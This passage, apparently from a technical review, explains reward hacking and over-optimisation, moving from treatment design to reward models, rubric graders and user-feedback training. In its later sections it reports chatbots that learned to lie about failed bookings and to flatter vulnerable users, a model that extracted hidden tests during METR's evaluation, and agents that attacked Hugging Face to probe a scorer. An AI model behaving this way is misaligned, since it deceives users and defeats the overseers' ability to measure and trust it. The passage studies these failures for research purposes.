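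MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) and MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of pessimism for policies learned from a fixed set of recordings. As *RENEW* describes them, MOPO lowers the predicted reward where the models in an ensemble disagree, and MOReL stops a simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold. A designer who stops runs should also give the stopping point a low value. Otherwise, if every step has a cost, a policy can improve its score by moving into states where the model is uncertain, just as it can by ending an episode early.

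*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version that stops a run when uncertainty is high at a single step or when the total uncertainty since the run began reaches a limit. The total matters because many small errors can add up to a large one. If each step adds 0.1 and the limit is 2, the run ends after 20 steps even though no single step was highly uncertain.

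Frauenknecht and colleagues also changed how the ensemble makes predictions. A common method picks one model at random for each step, which makes the simulated system look more random than the real one. They instead treat the models' predictions as noisy measurements of the same quantity and combine them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They report that this allows much longer simulated runs than earlier methods.

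Pessimism is a particular drawback in treatment design, where the aim is often a movement that the patient has never made. The fitted models are likely to disagree most about such movements, so a strong penalty on disagreement will favour the patient's current walk.

### Fits that share a mistake

An ensemble flags a possible error only when its members' predictions differ. In the earlier stimulation example, a straight line fitted to three measurements predicted a benefit of 80 at full strength, but the true benefit is zero. If many engineers repeated the measurements with a typical error of 0.5 and fitted their own lines, their predictions at full strength would have a standard deviation of only about 3. The optimiser would keep choosing full strength until λ reached about 23.

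The lines agree because they all rest on the assumption that each increase in strength adds the same benefit. A curve fitted to the original measurements could have matched them exactly and predicted no benefit at full strength. The difference between 80 and zero would have been an obvious warning.

Frauenknecht and colleagues state that disagreement between the models in an ensemble indicates error only if the models are flexible enough to represent the real system. When they combine predictions, they also assume that the ensemble is unbiased wherever they use it. Walking models that all take muscle strength from one published formula, or all leave out fatigue, can break both conditions. An ensemble should therefore vary the doubtful assumptions as well as the data, though this covers only the assumptions that the designer thought to question.

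The same weakness affects ensembles that estimate reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward wherever value estimates or human ratings disagree. The method explicitly assumes that the reward's error is limited by a quantity that grows with this disagreement. An insulin reward that counts money would break this assumption, because everyone can agree on what a dose costs even if the reward is wrong. In a language-model test, Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models achieved only a limited improvement over the reference policy.

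### Staying near a reference policy

A wrong reward may work well for ordinary behaviour and fail only when an optimiser finds unusual behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this. They call a written reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were always unrelated to the goal.

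The definition suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward when the optimised policy departs from the reference policy. Designers commonly measure this departure by comparing the actions that the two policies would take in the same state. This comparison is a poor safeguard for insulin dosing, because slightly smaller doses can lead to very different glucose levels.

Small changes to individual doses can add up to a large difference between policies over a day. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this difference with the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the reference policy does it, averaged over everything the new policy does, minus 1. In a simplified example, suppose the reference doses vary independently around a fixed average, and the new policy lowers each one by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single dose,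 χ² is only 0.01, but for the total of the day's 288 doses it is about 17. This is because the daily total falls by 28.8 standard deviations of one dose, while the reference policy's daily total has a standard deviation of only 17 in the same units.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in *occupancy*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that

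    gain in true reward  ≥  (1/r) × [ gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² compares occupancies. Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.36, the true reward must rise by at least 0.18. If the policy moves further away, and the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give such a guarantee.

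They can't calculate the difference in occupancy directly, so they train a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions and estimate χ² from its output. The table compares the two penalties, both using χ², in four simulations. The figures are medians of five training runs, and higher is better. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the available improvement that the occupancy penalty achieved.

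| Simulation | Reference policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Cars (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |

The penalty on actions prevented the disastrous insulin policy, but the patient did no better than under the reference policy. With the penalty on occupancy, treatment was much better, even though the reward prioritised saving money.

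These results somewhat overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer could not measure. Their theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires knowing r.

The method also needs a good reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* explains that if the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy poor, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward. In the epidemic, the best policy was far better than the reference, which may be why staying close to the reference achieved so little.

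The guarantee also fails if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does. For the man with bad knees, the natural reference policy is his present walk. The knee adduction moment may correlate well with joint force in that walk, but the guarantee no longer holds once the optimised walk bends the knee further than he ever does.

### Planning for the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same correlation but consider every reward that has it. For each policy, they find the reward in this set that gives the lowest score. They then choose the policy whose lowest score is highest, which is called a *max-min* method. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible result is

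    worst-case gain in true reward  =  r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the first example, where r was 0.8, g was 0.5 and χ² was 0.36, this gives a gain of at least 0.20 instead of 0.18. The formula subtracts g² because the proxy cannot rise without some change in behaviour, and the correlation makes that part of the change favourable on average. For the same r, the max-min bound is never lower than the one Laidlaw and colleagues proved.

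The weak point is r, which the designer can't calculate without knowing the true reward. If she assumes 0.8 in the example but the correct value is 0.5, the worst case becomes a loss of 0.04. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of r and kept the policy with the best worst-case result. The chosen values of r were 0.9 for insulin, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.3 for the cars. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and that without knowing it, the designer can't be sure which worst case is meaningful.

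The max-min policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with the occupancy penalty, as expected, since they were optimised for that score. They also remained competitive on the true reward. A broader test in the traffic and epidemic simulations used 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each level of correlation. Over a wide range of levels, the max-min policies' scores were higher on average and varied less.

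However, Liu and colleagues excluded from the worst-case score any run that reached states or actions the reference policy never visits. The worst reward there has no lower limit, so including those runs would have made the score meaningless, but they may also be the most dangerous runs. The original occupancy-penalty software still produced policies that visited such states. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too little training of the network that compares the policies, and more training greatly reduced the visits. A penalty based on a poor estimate of the difference between the policies can therefore fail without any sign in the score.

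Planning for the worst reward in the set can also make a policy too cautious, because some of those rewards are absurd. A designer who knows which quantities matter but not their weights can restrict the set to weighted sums of those quantities. Liu and colleagues found that this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a quantity the designer had left out.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

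A designer can correct the reward instead of restraining the optimiser. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that automates this correction. The method trains a policy on the written reward, then runs that policy and a reference policy in the simulator. A judge compares pairs of records, one from each policy, and the method learns from these comparisons a correction to add to the reward. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

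A comparison shows that two scores are in the wrong order, but not which one to change. Suppose a reward gives 10 to a walk in which the toes catch the ground, 8 to a walk with longer steps and 5 to the patient's present walk, but a therapist prefers the present walk to the one with catching toes. If the method raised the present walk's score above 10, the optimiser would choose that walk and never try the longer steps. The method therefore favours lowering the rejected walk's score. Once that score is below 5, the optimiser tries the longer steps.

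The method is also designed to leave the reward unchanged for pairs that it already ranks correctly. Without these two rules, the policies were worse and less stable in all four simulations.

After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative in three of the simulations and matched the best alternative for the cars. Each round required a lot of feedback, with 361 comparisons each for the cars and the tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the epidemic. An insulin comparison involved two records, each up to a week long. At one minute per comparison, a doctor would need about 25 hours for one insulin round, and an epidemic round would take 104 hours.

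Much of this work may be avoidable. The 1,521 insulin comparisons come from pairing each of 39 records from one policy with each of 39 from the other. A doctor with consistent preferences could sort all 78 records with roughly 400 comparisons, and the remaining answers could be read from the sorted list.

In the experiments, a program rather than people made the comparisons, using the true reward with some random errors. In the tomato simulation, the repaired policies became worse when errors were frequent enough that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

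Repair also needs a written reward that contains some useful information. When the starting reward was a random neural network, the method did not reach a nearly optimal policy. The quality of the reference policy mattered much less. A randomly initialised one worked about as well as the usual one, because the method uses the reference policy for contrast and doesn't keep the new policy close to it.

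Training a policy for longer can still exploit a repaired reward. In the insulin simulation, training a new policy for much longer than during the repair eventually made the patient's treatment worse. The paper advises using the same amount of training as during the repair. The judge is also given only simulated records, so the method can't correct errors in the model of the patient.

### Repairing a model from comparisons

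*RENEW* (2026) uses comparisons to correct the model itself. A judge sees two simulated events and chooses the more realistic one, and the method adjusts the model to make that event more probable. Asking which event was better could reinforce the model's errors, because the judge might choose a run in which a simulated robot finishes a maze sooner by passing through a wall.

A comparison contains much less information than a direct observation. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to reach roughly the accuracy obtained from 1,000 observed events. Repairing an existing model took far fewer, because the method could concentrate comparisons where the predictions of an ensemble differed. In mazes of four sizes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correct predictions from 84–88% to 94–97%. Spreading the same number evenly raised it only to 90–93%.

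Targeting the questions can also preserve the model's correct predictions. In a box-pushing puzzle game, 100,000 evenly spread comparisons raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number of targeted ones lowered it to 0.026.

A program that knew the correct rules supplied all of these answers too. The method relies on people recognising obvious violations of physics, such as a foot passing through the floor. A therapist would not notice that a simulated muscle was 20% too strong, although an optimiser could exploit the error. The method selects questions on which the ensemble's members disagree, so these questions are also unlikely to cover a mistake that every member shares.

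The maze experiment measured the model's accuracy, not the quality of policies optimised on it. An accurate model doesn't guarantee good policies, as the earlier example of the two gaits shows.

### Small changes on the person

The remaining approach is to make a small change to the treatment, measure the result, refit the model and choose the next change. This can work even with a poor model. In the stimulation example, the engineer could keep fitting a straight line but raise the strength by only one unit at a time, adding each new measurement to the fit.

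| Strength | Predicted benefit | Measured benefit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.3 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 24 | 9.3 |

At strength 6 the benefit falls for the first time, so she returns to 5, the true optimum. The patient briefly loses one unit of benefit. If she had followed the first line to full strength, he would have lost all the benefit. She can also tell from the growing shortfall that the line is wrong before the benefit starts to fall.

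Small changes take more time and measurements to evaluate because their effects are small. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, she needs 32 measurements at each of strengths 5 and 6 to estimate the one-unit difference between them with a standard error of 0.5. Larger steps would need fewer measurements but could do more harm.

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a similar cycle for a small robot that balances on one wheel. The robot collects data, a computer refits an ensemble and uses it to train a policy, and the robot tries the new policy. After 11 minutes of real movement, the policy clearly outperformed a model predictive controller.

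Another system adds a safety filter, which changes actions that would lead to a failure or to states where the model is uncertain. It reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with constrained reinforcement learning, but it does not strictly guarantee safety. As data accumulate, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter allows more actions. Staged use can therefore reduce the performance lost to pessimism, because each small change provides data for judging the next one.

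A robot can fall many times while it learns, but even one serious fall may be unacceptable for a patient. The closest clinical example is an insulin study in which Kovatchev and colleagues re-optimised each person's settings every two weeks. This approach suits blood glucose control because sensors detect a bad change within hours and the person can usually reverse it.

Staged use fails when harm is delayed, sudden or permanent. If a new gait damages cartilage over several years, measurements every two weeks may show only success. The engineer must also measure the outcome that matters to the patient, because refitting improves the model's predictions only for the quantities she measures. Surgery on the bone can't be staged, so the decision depends entirely on prior evidence from the model and earlier patients.

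## What this implies for rewards in learned systems

In all the examples so far, somebody wrote the cost or reward as a formula. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so developers of language models often fit the reward to people's judgements. The reward is itself a fitted model, with errors that an optimiser can exploit.

### A reward fitted to judgements

Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. A neural network called the *reward model* then learns to give each answer a score r, so that

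    probability that a rater prefers A to B  =  1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores 1 point more than another should win 73% of the time. Finally, the developer optimises the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a limit on how far it may depart from its starting point. Each part has a counterpart in treatment design:

| Treatment design | Language model |
|---|---|
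| Written cost or reward | Reward model (the proxy) |
| Measurements of the patient | Raters' comparisons |
| Limit on departure from a reference policy | Limit on departure from the starting model |
| Trial on the patient | Judgement of new answers by people or a stronger judge |

The error in the score again has two parts:

    learned score − true value
        =  [ learned score − raters' judgement ]    fitting error
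        +  [ raters' judgement − true value ]       rating error

More comparisons reduce only the fitting error. If raters prefer long, confident answers to correct ones, a perfectly fitted reward model will too.

### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means pursuing a proxy so far that the true objective starts to get worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

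| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the model's ordinary answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, so the reward model looks good. Now suppose the developer uses *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The averages become

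| Answers written (n) | Reward-model score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With four answers, the choice is usually between A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly. With 256, C almost always appears and gets the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true, or *gold*, score. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised language models against the smaller models, and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold score.

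They measured departure from the starting model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

    best-of-n:                 d × (α − β d)
    reinforcement learning:    d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. By the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

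They also showed that independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The observed fall must therefore come from another kind of error, such as a rare bad answer that the reward model scores highly. In their experiments, a penalty on KL divergence acted only like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

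Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted it well. However, true quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes conditions under which it rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

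More comparisons allow more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified problem in which the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

    gain in true reward  ≤  σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

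Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, raising the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The permitted departure K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling K requires roughly squaring M, for example from 1,000 to a million.

In experiments over that range of M, the best gold score closely followed the predicted square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. For that model, log M fitted the results almost as well (0.990), but linear growth in M fitted badly (0.571). As in the 2022 experiments, a large reward model supplied the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as the things to test next.

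### When a language model does the grading

Developers can make a reward easier to read by writing a *rubric*, a list of criteria, for each question. A second language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This looks more like a sum of cost terms, but the second model can still mark answers incorrectly.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge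 couldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

Their remedy leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so no single criterion earns a reward every time. Leaving out half the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points, but did not remove its cause.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated grader errors from gaps in the rubric. At each stage of training, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions.

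Before training, the weak grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The later figures are much higher because they count only criteria the model had just gained credit for, and because optimisation favours answers the grader overrates. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on optimised ones.

Of the two brackets, the better grader reduced only the fitting error, because the rubric still left out things that matter. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had improved completeness, which the rubrics rewarded, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined.

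Answers can also earn high scores by claiming to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes such answers and regrades them with instructions to ignore these claims and quote supporting text. After 600 training steps in one run, all eight answers to a question received full marks for 41.2% of questions, so the scores no longer reflected any differences in quality among those answers.

The limit on departure may not catch such failures. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. On a 320-question test, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007. A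 limit loose enough to allow useful learning would probably have allowed this decline too.

### Fitting a reward to one person

A reward model fitted to many raters represents an average of their preferences. A personalised one should represent one user's preferences, as a fitted walking model represents one patient, but there is much less data to fit it to. One recorded stride gives thousands of measurements, while a choice between two answers gives at most one bit. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and few users will ever make that many.

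Personalised methods therefore share most of the model between users. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, began with an existing reward model that represents each answer by 4,096 numbers. They learned a few directions in that space, common to everyone, and gave each user u a weight on each direction:

    reward for user u  =  (answer's numbers) × (shared directions) × (shared weights + u's own departures)

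Setting the departures to zero leaves a single reward for everyone, so the developer can measure what the personal part adds.

Personalising the weights brought no measurable gain in accuracy. In a data set with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, the existing reward model predicted 64% of new choices. The shared weights raised this to 67%, and removing each user's departures from them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, personal weights fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, and even 50 comparisons brought no gain. The result was the same in a second data set, which had over 1,000 users but far fewer comparisons each.

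To test whether this means the method can't detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with known, conflicting preferences. Each user's own fitted reward predicted 91% of choices, against 52% for a shared reward. Adding an artificial preference to the second data set also raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong preferences with that little data, but it could still miss weaker ones or ones that the 4,096 numbers represent differently.

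An earlier method, LoRe, did worse than the existing reward model. It predicted 99.5% of the choices used to fit it but only 61% of new ones. LoRe's published results were better, but Eldagla and colleagues, citing correspondence with its developers, report that a bug had affected those results.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions. Each question had one answer that met the particular user's requirements and one designed to ignore them. Without any information about the user, the best model chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. The models fine-tuned for personalisation scored 49–68%.

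The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personalised methods, because some of them need several questions per user and the benchmark has only one. Human annotators also rated the chosen answers as more helpful (4.9–5.0 out of 5) than the rejected ones (4.3–4.6), so a model could get some pairs right by general quality alone, without judging personal fit.

A user's writing may be more informative than a handful of ratings. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranked candidate answers using only the text of the user's profile. On three data sets, this ranking matched the best method fitted to users' labelled comparisons.

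Leaving a useless personal term in the reward isn't harmless, because an optimiser can look for the answers where its errors are largest.

### Ratings that the system can influence

As discussed earlier, the model's predictions may fail because a patient adapts to the treatment. When the reward is the user's own rating, the system can raise that rating by changing the user or by controlling what the user knows.

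Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. They started with a safety-trained model that rarely behaved badly and trained it on the ratings after each round of conversations.

In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues concede that this second set-up is unrealistic.

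In the same study's therapy task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encouraged them, while it gave the others appropriate advice. Someone who checks 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

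The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

No real users took part, so the experiments don't show how common such ratings are. The simulated vulnerable users also had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible, although the result held without that clue. Williams, Carroll and colleagues expect a separate model for each user to make the problem worse, but they did not test this. Their prediction seems likely, since such a model could learn one person's weaknesses without first recognising the person.

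### When the system works on the grader

Agents that write and run programs can sometimes access the grader. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this in June when it was estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

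| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The result varies more than twentyfold with the scoring rule, although the model's behaviour is the same. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model could do honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR believed, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

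METR was only measuring, but if a developer took training rewards from a grader that counts such attempts as successes, training would strengthen the cheating.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the required answers but believed the scorer would check how they got them. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check.

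### What carries over from written costs

Some practices from treatment design apply almost unchanged to learned systems. For example, a developer using a rubric can report each group of criteria separately, and so see when completeness rises while correctness falls, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

Developers can also look for faults before training begins. Most remedies act during training, but *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics beforehand. This is the nearest equivalent to a dry run, though it tests only the rubric. The artificial users with known preferences similarly test a fitting method.

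A measure of quality kept out of training is as valuable here as in a clinic. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the training reward stood at about 0.50 at step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%, a problem that only the separate measure revealed. Yang and colleagues could have used their stronger judge to stop at step 240. Choosing the best of the 30 versions they graded is itself a mild form of optimisation, so a different judge should evaluate the chosen one.

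Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs fewer resources. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how likely the model is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's requirements, the gap between the two probabilities narrows. In their four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak grader's score showed no peak.

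Medial thrust gait showed why a proxy needs testing on the behaviour that optimisation produces. Ma and colleagues tested their own benchmark this way. They used reward models to select answers and to train language models, then compared the quality of the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. Quality agreed better with these scores than with scores from earlier benchmarks. Updating the reward model with fresh human feedback after each round of optimisation resembles refitting a patient's model after each small change. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

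Other protections are weaker for learned rewards. An engineer can read a gait cost and notice that nothing in it keeps the toes off the ground. When the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, Liu and colleagues can likewise use the weights in their worst-case reward to see which faults would do the most damage. A neural network has no such list of terms. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret their shared direction by comparing it with directions for named concepts, which they derived from example texts. But changing the language model that wrote the examples altered the concept directions by more than the similarities they were trying to measure.

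The laws of motion also rule out most ways of cheating in a walking simulation. Almost nothing limits what a language model can write, so it can claim to have checked an answer as easily as it can write any other sentence. Programs and mathematical proofs are partial exceptions because a computer can check them, but GPT-5.6 Sol's search for hidden tests shows that such checks need protection too. An agent with access to files and networks might be able to reach the software that scores it, which a gait solver cannot do.

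### A trained policy need not pursue its reward

Some alignment researchers object that this attention to rewards is based on a mistake. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how training changes the policy. The finished policy can act without receiving any reward, and training does not require it to represent or seek the reward. A gait solver is different because it chooses a movement for its low value of the written cost.

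If every user in training likes sound advice, a chatbot that gives sound advice earns the same reward as one that says whatever the user will like. The two behave differently only when a user dislikes sound advice, so the training reward can't determine which one the developer gets.

Some of the evidence fits this view. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues had their chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by the user's well-being rather than the rating. This is weak evidence, because such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went to great lengths to satisfy a check that apparently did not exist, so their behaviour followed a mistaken belief about the scorer.

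The objection does not apply when a reward model selects answers in use, as in best-of-n, because answers it wrongly scores highly then go directly to the user. When the reward is used only in training, it still determines which behaviour is strengthened. The booking chatbot learned to lie because lies earned better ratings, whether or not it had anything like a desire for ratings.

The objection is right that developers can't infer how a policy will behave from its reward alone. The tomato-watering robot had a faulty reward, but when it started from the reference policy it never used the sprinkler to exploit the fault. Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee a good policy, because several policies can earn the same reward in training and act differently afterwards. Developers therefore need to test the policy in situations where those policies would act differently. For the booking chatbot,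 they could compare what it reports about failed bookings when the user can see the error and when the user can't.
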